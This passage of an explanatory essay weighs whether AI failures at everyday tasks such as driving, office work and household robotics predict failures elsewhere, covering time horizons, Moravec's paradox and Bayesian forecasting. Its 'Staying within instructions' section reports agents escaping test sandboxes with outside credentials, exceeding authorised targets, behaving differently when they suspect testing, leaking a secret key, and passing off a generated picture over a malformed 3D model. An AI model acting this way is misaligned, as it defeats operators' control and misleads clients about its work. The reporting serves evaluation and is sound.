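|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 18% | 37% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than it would have if its failures came only from small mistakes adding up over time. This suggests that many of its failures had little to do with a task's length. Some ten-minute tasks required an ability the model lacked, while it could do everything required for some all-day tasks. Breaking a large job into ten-minute pieces would therefore help an employer less than a calculation based only on accumulating mistakes would suggest.

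The ratio is only rough, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, and the model dates from November 2025. Still, headlines about a horizon of several hours can mislead an employer who needs four successes in five, because the horizon at that success rate can be a tenth as long.

Newer benchmarks differ on whether longer tasks are harder for AI agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take over 163 minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents than short ones, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that it couldn't calculate a meaningful time horizon. The kinds of tasks involved may explain the difference. An expense claim takes a long time because each part depends on the others, while a digital painting takes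 a person hours mainly because people paint slowly.

### Learning on the job

A human assistant may be of little use in the first week but indispensable by the third month. Language models do most of their learning before customers use them, and ordinary use doesn't change the underlying model. Developers partly make up for this by letting the assistant keep notes and reread them at the start of the next job.

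The newest models can learn quickly within a single job. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, which had no public instructions as far as he could tell. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try, work that most human assistants couldn't have done in a month.

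Learning across jobs is harder to judge because the benchmarks barely test it. Each task in OSWorld 2.0 starts from a freshly prepared computer, and each freelance project is separate. The agents are worst at working out facts that nobody has told them, such as an employee number that appears only in an old report. A human assistant with six months in the office would know where to find it, but the agents are more fairly compared with a temp on the first morning, who might not.

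Tests on an organisation's own work compare AI models with human staff more directly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Anthropic, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, judges the model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". These results show that a model can top the public rankings without matching the people it would replace. They don't show that poor learning was the cause, since the models may have lacked skill or judgment from the start.

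### Asking for help at the right moment

Asking a question is worthwhile when guessing would do more harm on average than interrupting. If an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance it has picked the wrong hotel, and the wrong hotel would waste $200, guessing costs $20 on average. Almost any employer would rather spend a minute answering. If the choice is between two shades of blue for a folder, the assistant should pick one without asking.

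To make that calculation, an assistant needs a fairly accurate idea of how likely it is to be wrong. If it is too optimistic about its own work, it will ask too rarely. *OSWorld 2.0* tests whether agents ask by giving them a simulated user who knows certain facts and answers questions, but agents often guessed instead. On the tasks that depend on asking, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. There are only six such tasks, so the difference between the two models doesn't mean much, but guessing was also among the main weaknesses across the benchmark.

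Waymo's cars often stop for help when they are unsure. An office agent's owner would likewise be better off if it asked a question instead of filing the wrong claim, even though an agent that doesn't ask looks more independent than the cars.

### Staying within instructions

A human assistant who can't open a locked file will usually ask for the password. A few might search a colleague's desk for it, but most employers would fire someone who did. AI agents have tended to take this kind of unauthorized step when they couldn't finish a job any other way.

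Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could not be solved without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

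This is a large improvement, and the rate in ordinary office work should be lower because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than most earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% is too low. Anthropic says these suspicions make the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

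OpenAI had a similar success with one model, followed by a setback with the next. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

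Agents also do unrequested damage without escaping the environment they were given. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a software project as instructed and published a secret access key along with it. Another noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from that model. The 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A client who looked only at the picture would not have known that the 3D model was faulty.

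### What agents do better than people

Agents are already much faster than people at a lot of office work. The Center for AI Safety says they finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes on an OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the median time for a person, though it still leaves many of the tasks incomplete.

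AI assistants can also read far more material than human assistants. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business for him, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. A human assistant could read any one of them at least as well, but would need weeks to read them all.

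An AI assistant can also work as a team of copies of itself, which no person can do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, and the result ran on a laptop. This is Anthropic's own account of one experiment, and a prototype is much easier to build than a system that millions of people can depend on. Still, a manager couldn't recruit and brief a thousand programmers in eight days, let alone get working software from them.

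In some specialist work, agents beat nearly all adults on quality as well as speed. Besides their results in mathematics, they are exceptional at finding security flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2, working largely on its own, completed a calculation that had proved too laborious to finish in 2003, about how black holes form in very small theoretical universes.

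## Whether failure at everyday tasks predicts failure elsewhere

Many people who doubt that human-level machines will arrive soon argue that because machines fail at what ordinary people find easy, they will fail even more badly at what people find hard. An assistant that sends an invoice to the wrong customer, for example, has failed at work that most school-leavers could do, so it seems to have no hope at work that takes a doctorate.

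Failure at everyday tasks would predict failure at harder ones if people and machines shared one scale of difficulty. Children learning arithmetic come close to sharing one. A child who can't subtract can't do long division, so a teacher who sees the first failure can skip the harder questions. If machines were like this, each would pass every task below some point on the human scale and fail every task above it. A single machine that fails an easy task and passes a much harder one refutes this strict version of the claim. Judging the looser version, that human difficulty is a useful but imperfect guide, takes more evidence.

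A machine that can't drive lacks part of the full range of human abilities whether driving is easy or hard, so the lower-bound argument holds even if failure at everyday tasks doesn't predict failure elsewhere. The difficulty of driving relative to other tasks matters when someone uses a robotaxi's trouble with traffic cones to make a prediction about automated science or programming.

### Moravec's paradox

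In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. She points out that some of the hardest tasks for machines are things people do without much thought, such as holding a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Chess, Go and complex mathematical problems had turned out to be relatively easy. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible.

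Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over a very long time, natural selection has improved the parts of the brain that animals use to see, move and survive. Deliberate reasoning evolved late, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People are therefore superb at seeing but only passable at reasoning, so a machine needs far more skill to match their vision than to match their reasoning. Because perception is mostly unconscious, people don't notice how much work it takes, and engineers can't simply write down the steps.

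Mitchell was arguing against optimists such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. A driver needs about a second to see that a road is closed, but ten years later Waymo's cars were still driving into closed work zones. Mitchell also criticised researchers at Google DeepMind for describing Go as one of the most challenging domains. Go is challenging for people, but the psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades would be much harder for a machine.

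The paradox supports the claim that a machine's success at mathematics is no reason to expect it to drive well. By the same reasoning, bad driving is no reason to expect failure at mathematics, so the paradox is less useful to a sceptic who wants to argue from the failures of self-driving cars to failure at everything else.

The evolutionary explanation also doesn't settle which tasks will stay hard. Conversation was on Mitchell's list in 2021, and ChatGPT was conversing with the public by the end of 2022. The supply of training material may matter as much as evolution. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that robots don't have the internet-scale text that benefits language models. The robotics company Figure tested a humanoid robot on chores in 30 homes it had never entered. The robot completed 56% of its tasks after training on a large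 collection of recorded human behaviour, compared with 9% for a similar system without that training, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has independently reviewed them. If they are accurate, much of the robot's difficulty came from a shortage of examples, which a company can address.

### Mathematics and laundry

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the 43 problems in Tier 4 as exceptionally difficult even by that standard. Epoch normally reports scores on the 41 problems it keeps private, so 97.6% would mean 40 correct answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1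 Sol, solved them all in a run that Epoch began on 29 September, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models' scores warrant some caution.

Few adults could begin to solve one of these problems. Yet Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored only 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, and an office worker wouldn't score 100% either. But it would still be very hard to place a model with these scores on a scale that put research mathematics above paperwork.

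Comparing Astra's mathematics with Waymo's trouble on freeways is less informative than giving one model both kinds of task, because the cars run different software. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

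GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Their main problem was grasping. Whenever a model managed to move a box to a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

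All nine models got full marks for walking a robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, a task very close to Mitchell's example of the crowded pavement. A separate controller helped them by keeping the robot balanced. Even so, the results don't fit a simple rule that everyday physical tasks are hard for machines, because two such tasks were at opposite ends of the test's range of scores.

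Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios twice, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real home. But the results show that a model can respond well to a written description of a situation and still mishandle the same situation when it has to work out for itself what is around it.

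Failures can also come from the equipment. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls. With new tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but anyone who had judged Astra by its results with the original controls would probably have underestimated it.

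Other robots already do some chores. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra used a real humanoid robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, choosing from ready-made skills such as walking and picking things up. This shows that the system can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably. Global Times' *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* describes a robot that made breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan, though people who tried robot housekeeping complained that tidying four books could take more than five minutes.

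Test results for household robots also depend heavily on the test. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* cites two figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Leading systems succeeded nearly 90% of the time on RLBench, a simulated test of robot skills, but the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks, was 12.4%. Mitchell had warned that researchers tend to name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, which leads people to read too much into the scores.

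Machines also still fail at much of what people find hardest. Epoch AI has collected 68 of the unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who knows Erdős's problems well, roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of similar importance by August 2026.

| | Machines do well | Machines do badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for most people** | Holding a conversation; walking a simulated robot through a warehouse | Loading a washing machine; recognising a closed freeway lane every time |
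| **Hard for most people** | FrontierMath Tier 4; finding security flaws in software | Most important unsolved problems in mathematics |

If people and machines shared a scale of difficulty, it would be hard to find tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. If Moravec's paradox were a law, no task would be easy for both or hard for both. The paradox probably seems more like a law than it is because people remember the surprising cases, and nobody is surprised when a computer fails at a problem that has defeated every mathematician.

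### Time horizons in different kinds of work

Tasks can be ranked by how long they take a person, as METR does with its time horizons. This scale is useful within software, where models do worse on longer tasks on average, but the relation is loose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

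METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If length alone set the odds, and each attempt at these tasks were like tossing a coin, the agent would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them:

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

It actually did so on about two-thirds, so its failures, like those of Opus 4.5, often had little to do with length.

AI performance can differ greatly between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR compared its time horizon for software tasks, then about an hour and a half, with horizons estimated from other benchmarks. In the early results, Tesla's self-driving had roughly the same horizon as contest mathematics, science questions and video understanding. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen, as much office work requires, was about 100 times shorter, or around a minute.

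A similar horizon doesn't mean that a system is equally useful, however. A 50% horizon of 90 minutes is impressive for a mathematician's assistant, but a car with that horizon would need rescuing on half of its 90-minute trips. If its failures came at a constant rate, the longest drive it could complete 99.9% of the time would be

90 minutes × log₂(1 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.13 minutes

or about eight seconds.

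The ordering has also changed since 2025. Epoch AI once used OSWorld, a benchmark of two-minute computer tasks, to explain why an hour-long time horizon on software tasks hadn't led to the automation of short everyday jobs. Tasks of this kind were then the furthest behind, with people scoring about 73% on OSWorld and the best systems a little over 40%. By June 2026, the leading models had passed the human score.

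METR found similar exponential trends across domains, at different levels. If a lagging domain improves as fast as software was improving, it will reach the leaders' current level after a delay. A domain 100 times behind is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings behind, which takes between two and four years to close at four to seven months per doubling. This calculation only works if the trends continue, and METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

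How hard a task is for humans may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR's own tasks are self-contained and a program can score the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. This suggests generalising from failures more carefully, by asking what made a task hard and looking for the same feature elsewhere. A car's failure at an unfamiliar roadworks site is some evidence that a robot will struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen, but very weak evidence that a model will struggle with a mathematics problem whose answer a computer can check.

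### Whether driving is an unusual job

Christiano, who lost his bets on how soon robotaxis would spread, argued in 2023 against generalizing from driving to everything else. He thought nobody really knew whether driving was an easy problem that machines should solve many years before software engineering, though people treat it as one. Humans evolved to be extremely good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could easily be as hard for machines as engineering or science. He denied making an excuse after the fact, saying that the idea that perception is simple had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

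He also thought that driving depends to an unusual degree on never making a serious mistake. Driving is easy most of the time, and the job is largely to avoid errors in the rare moments when it isn't. Software engineers, by contrast, can think about their code and test it before anyone uses it, and the exceptional moments in their work are more often chances to do something valuable than to cause a disaster.

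The crash figures for human drivers support him. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is 10,600 hours of driving, or more than five years of full-time work. An office worker would rarely go that long without making a mistake that costs someone money.

But unsupervised office work also needs to be reliable. An agent that pays 2,000 invoices a month and gets 99% of them right sends 20 wrong payments. If a second program compares each invoice with the original order and catches 95% of the mistakes, one wrong payment a month gets through. That may be better than the human clerk managed, but the check works only because there is an order to compare with. A program can't check in this way whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether the company has hired the right person.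 If a human has to check those, the agent is still working under supervision.

Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason not to predict the future of programming from the history of robotaxis. It is a weaker reason to disregard that history when forecasting machines that can do everything humans can, including surgery and childcare as well as driving. Christiano concluded from self-driving that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than outsiders expect, and he thought this would apply throughout machine learning.

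The software engineer Steve Newman offered a reason to generalise from driving that doesn't depend on a shared scale. He argued in 2023 that the difficulty of some problems becomes clear only gradually. A car has to stay in its lane before its developers can learn how it reacts to windblown rubbish. It then has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many emergency crews. Each success exposes another difficulty, so developers keep finding that they have more left to do than they thought. Waymo, for example, discovered how badly its cars handled freeway work zones only after it had started carrying passengers on freeways.

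Newman thought AGI would be the same kind of problem, and that forecasts based on what machines could already do would usually be too optimistic. The move from OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0 fits his account, since the longer tasks exposed weaknesses that the two-minute tasks had hidden. FrontierMath can't reveal hidden difficulties in this way because its list of problems is fixed in advance. A score of 97.6% also doesn't measure the ability to decide which problems are worth attempting, which a professional mathematician needs.

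He allowed an exception that supports the optimists, though. People once assumed that playing chess well required general intelligence, but it didn't. Machines could master other tasks just as suddenly if those tasks also have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. His argument is a reason to lengthen forecasts for large, open-ended jobs, but it doesn't identify which jobs will take longest.

### From "not yet" to "never"

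Some people generalise over time as well as across tasks, reasoning that because no machine has done something so far, no machine ever will. In 1950, Turing collected such claims under the heading "arguments from various disabilities". They included claims that no machine would ever learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

Turing noticed that people who said machines could never do certain things rarely gave reasons. He suspected they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He thought this was a poor sample, and that an English child who reasoned the same way might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought many of the limits came from the very small storage capacity of most machines, which engineers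 were already increasing.

His list mixes claims about behavior with claims about minds. An observer might see a machine learn from experience, but a machine could enjoy strawberries only if it had a mind, and whether machines can have minds is a separate question.

Today's cars and assistants are still a poor sample for claims about behaviour, because a small number of companies built them over a few decades, using related methods and whatever computers they could afford. Someone judging by the assistants on sale in 2015 might have concluded that no machine could follow a conversation, but language models now do.

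Even a long record of failure adds little to the case for "never". Suppose a human-level machine is possible, and that in every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research as a field, there was a 1% chance that somebody would build one. The chance of having none by 2026 would still be about half:

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

Going 70 years without a human-level machine was certain if such a machine is impossible, and about 50% likely if it had a 1% chance of arriving each year. Someone who started out giving impossibility a 1% chance should therefore now give it about 2%. The yearly chance was surely below 1% in the 1960s, so the 70 years without one are even weaker evidence that it is impossible.

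Optimists can make the opposite mistake, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the *first-step fallacy*. They assume that AI research has been on a continuous path towards human-level intelligence from the start, so any improvement counts as progress towards it. Mitchell repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

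When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman suggested that people might later say AGI was created around then, perhaps with that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark alongside the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra got that score with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard software. Both scores were records, but the organisers said that mastering the puzzles doesn't prove AGI, because closed worlds with fixed rules leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

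Dreyfus's warning doesn't show that today's models are the wrong approach to human-level machines. One test is whether progress on one kind of task spreads to others, as it should if the models are becoming more general. The evidence is mixed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its index for software. In the humanoid robot test, though, two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 46.1 and 71.0. OpenAI may have trained the newer one partly on robot control, in which case the improvement is weaker evidence of generality.

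A claim that a task is impossible for machines also covers machines that nobody has built, so it needs a premise about what all machines have in common. Inventors failed for centuries to build both perpetual motion machines and aeroplanes, and to an observer the failures looked much the same. The law of conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, including untried ones, but no law ruled out aeroplanes, and birds already showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

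Driving is more like flight, because human brains and bodies already do it. To show that no machine could drive, a sceptic would have to name something human drivers have, that driving requires, and that no machine could have or replace. Some philosophers have proposed candidates, such as a living body with needs of its own. A robotaxi stuck at a dark traffic signal doesn't support that proposal, because an ordinary software fault would also leave it stuck.

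## How far these gaps should lower a forecast

A robotaxi stuck at a dark traffic signal might be a reason to expect human-level machines later rather than sooner, though it can't show that machines will never drive as people do. A gap in today's products lowers the chance that human-level machines are near only if the gap is less likely when they are near than when they aren't. For example, robotaxis' inability to perform surgery shouldn't change a forecast, because they would be unable to do so whether or not human-level machines were near.

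### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that a machine with full-range human-level behaviour will exist by the end of 2036. The gap she has in mind is that, at the end of 2026, no car can drive without human help wherever an ordinary driver could. She can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the gap if human-level machines are near, divided by its probability if they aren't.

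The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before considering self-driving cars, a forecaster gives human-level machines a 30% chance of arriving by 2036. She thinks the cars' shortcomings were 60% probable if such machines will arrive by then and 95% probable if they won't.

likelihood ratio = 0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63

odds beforehand = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

odds afterwards ≈ 0.43 × 0.63 ≈ 0.27

probability afterwards ≈ 0.27 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 21%

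Counting gives the same answer. In 300 out of 1,000 possible worlds, a human-level machine arrives by 2036, and 180 of those 300 have the gap in 2026. In the other 700, the machine doesn't arrive by 2036, and 665 of those have the gap. She knows she lives in one of the 845 worlds with the gap, and the machine arrives by 2036 in 180 of them, or 21%.

The gap costs her nine percentage points. Hardly any of that depends on the 95%, because raising it to 100% would lower the result only to 20%. The 60% matters much more:

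| Chance of the gap in 2026 if human-level machines are near | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 29% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4% |

Someone who expects a general machine to learn driving along with everything else should choose a number near the top of the table, because cars could then remain limited until shortly before that machine appears. Someone who expects engineers to solve driving ten years before they can build a general machine should choose a number near the bottom. Brooks's inference from driving to a long delay for AGI depends on this second view. Much of the disagreement about what cars show is therefore about the order in which the two abilities will arrive.

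The number should also be lower for earlier dates. It would be quite surprising for the best robotaxis to need remote help every 200 miles in 2026 if human-level machines were coming in 2028, and less surprising if those machines were coming in 2036. The forecaster should also choose her numbers knowing that she will have to raise her forecast accordingly if the gap closes.

### Where forecasters start

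Forecasters start from very different numbers. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) gave transformative AI roughly a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%, although they allowed ten more years. They required machines that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human, and Christiano may have had a lower bar in mind.

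In odds, 30% is 3 to 7 and 0.4% is 1 to 249, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 107. Moving from the first to the second would take about ten independent pieces of evidence as strong as the gap in driving, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.63, so the state of robotaxis can't explain most of the difference.

Missed predictions about cars can also lower a forecast by making a forecaster trust optimists, including herself, less. This effect was small for Christiano, who thinks he has been wrong about AI at a similar rate in both directions.

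### Other explanations for the gap

The worked example assumed that the gap could exist only because machines lack the ability to drive. If something else could have caused it anyway, the gap is more likely whether or not human-level machines are near, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

Suppose there was a 50% chance that some other obstacle, such as regulation, would have kept the gap open even if the software had been good enough. If human-level machines are near, the software is good enough in 40% of cases, and half of those would still show a gap. That raises the chance of a gap from 60% to 80%. If they aren't near, the chance rises only from 95% to 97.5%.

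| Chance that another obstacle would have caused the gap anyway | Gap if near | Gap if not near | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 97.5% | 0.82 | 26% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.5% | 0.96 | 29% |

The forecaster then has to decide how plausible the other obstacles are.

The most common alternative explanation is safety rules. California's freeway ban doesn't count as a separate explanation, because it was mostly a consequence of the cars' limited ability. Liability could still matter, because a company that has to pay for its cars' crashes may wait until they are far safer than people. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is at least consistent with that. Waymo's freeway tests outside California, where the rules don't restrict the cars, could show whether the main obstacle is the rules or the software. It would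 be the software if the staff behind the wheel often had to take over near roadworks, and the rules if they hardly ever did.

Another possible obstacle is the cost of each ride. A robotaxi company pays for its cars whether or not they have passengers, so it might leave the busiest hours to human drivers even if its software were perfect. Cost can also explain why a company serves Phoenix and not a small town in Montana. If Waymo could send a car to Montana the day after somebody offered to pay the full cost of the trip, then money was the obstacle. But at the end of 2026, no buyer could get a car that drives itself everywhere, at any price.

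Bouchard's worry about the size of a car's computer is easier to test. A company could take the sensor recordings from a drive into a closed lane and run them through a much larger model in a data centre. If the larger model recognised the closure, the car's small computer would be part of the cause, and the failure would be little evidence about machines in data centres. The best driving models that Baniodeh and colleagues trained were small, which is weak evidence against blaming the computer's size.

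Building a fleet also takes time, but a shortage of vehicles doesn't seem to have held Waymo back. In 2018, it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but seven years later it had only about 2,000 cars. In any case, the forecaster's gap doesn't depend on the number of cars. A single car that could cross the country without help, including through cities its makers had never prepared it for, would close it.

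Finally, a company may fall short because it is badly run, and comparing it with its rivals is the obvious way to check. Apple's delay with Siri was better evidence about Apple than about assistants, because Amazon had already released its rebuilt Alexa. By contrast, no company has a car that can drive everywhere. Bad management might explain Cruise's shutdown, announced in December 2024, but it is hard to blame every company's shortfall on unrelated management failures.

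Rules, costs and slow factories explain the small number of robotaxis much better than they explain what each robotaxi can't do. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 or 2116* claims that self-driving cars remained at roughly the same level of deployment as five or even ten years earlier. Waymo's growth has made that claim out of date. Even if it were true, it would be weak evidence against human-level machines arriving soon, because these obstacles could all keep deployment low. A better argument for sceptics is that no company has even one car that needs neither operating limits nor remote help.

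### Performance and competence

Sometimes a machine fails a task for a reason unrelated to the ability the task is supposed to test. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has the competence but performs badly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In these terms, a measured competence gap is strictly a gap in performance, because a test records only what a product does.

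Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers question whether a language model that succeeds at a task is really competent, but rarely ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused a failure.

A test can hide a model's ability by demanding an extra skill. To test a model's grammar, a researcher can ask it which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". She can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following its rules.

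Comparisons with people can also be unfair when machines face extra demands. In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

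A model may also have too little computation to use an ability it has. It can fail a hard mathematics problem when it has to answer briefly but solve the same problem when it can reason for longer. Millière and Rathkopf's third cause is interference inside the network. A model learning clock arithmetic can develop a general method while answers it memorised earlier still disrupt its results.

Robots run into similar trouble. GPT-6 Astra struggled with the bottles until it got better controls. Those early failures should hardly lower a forecast, because clumsy controls would have caused them whether or not human-level machines were near. Engineers can also replace controls much faster than they can invent a missing ability.

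But sceptics and optimists can disagree about which demands are extra. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so they find this easier.

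For driving, the same question has a clearer answer in most cases. If a car's software would know what to do about a closed lane but can't recognise the cones, the failure counts against its driving, because recognising cones is part of driving. Its poor vision would be an extra obstacle only in a test of common sense. A forecast of full-range human-level behaviour also covers ordinary conditions such as November rain, so a car that can drive well only in ideal conditions falls short of it. Distinguishing poor vision from poor common sense helps mainly in judging how long a failure is likely to last.

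Comparing a machine's mistakes with people's can also expose a double standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this can happen in grammar tests, when researchers expect near-perfect scores from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips. An employer applies the same double standard if she blames a clerk's double booking on tiredness but treats an AI assistant's double booking as proof that it doesn't understand calendars.

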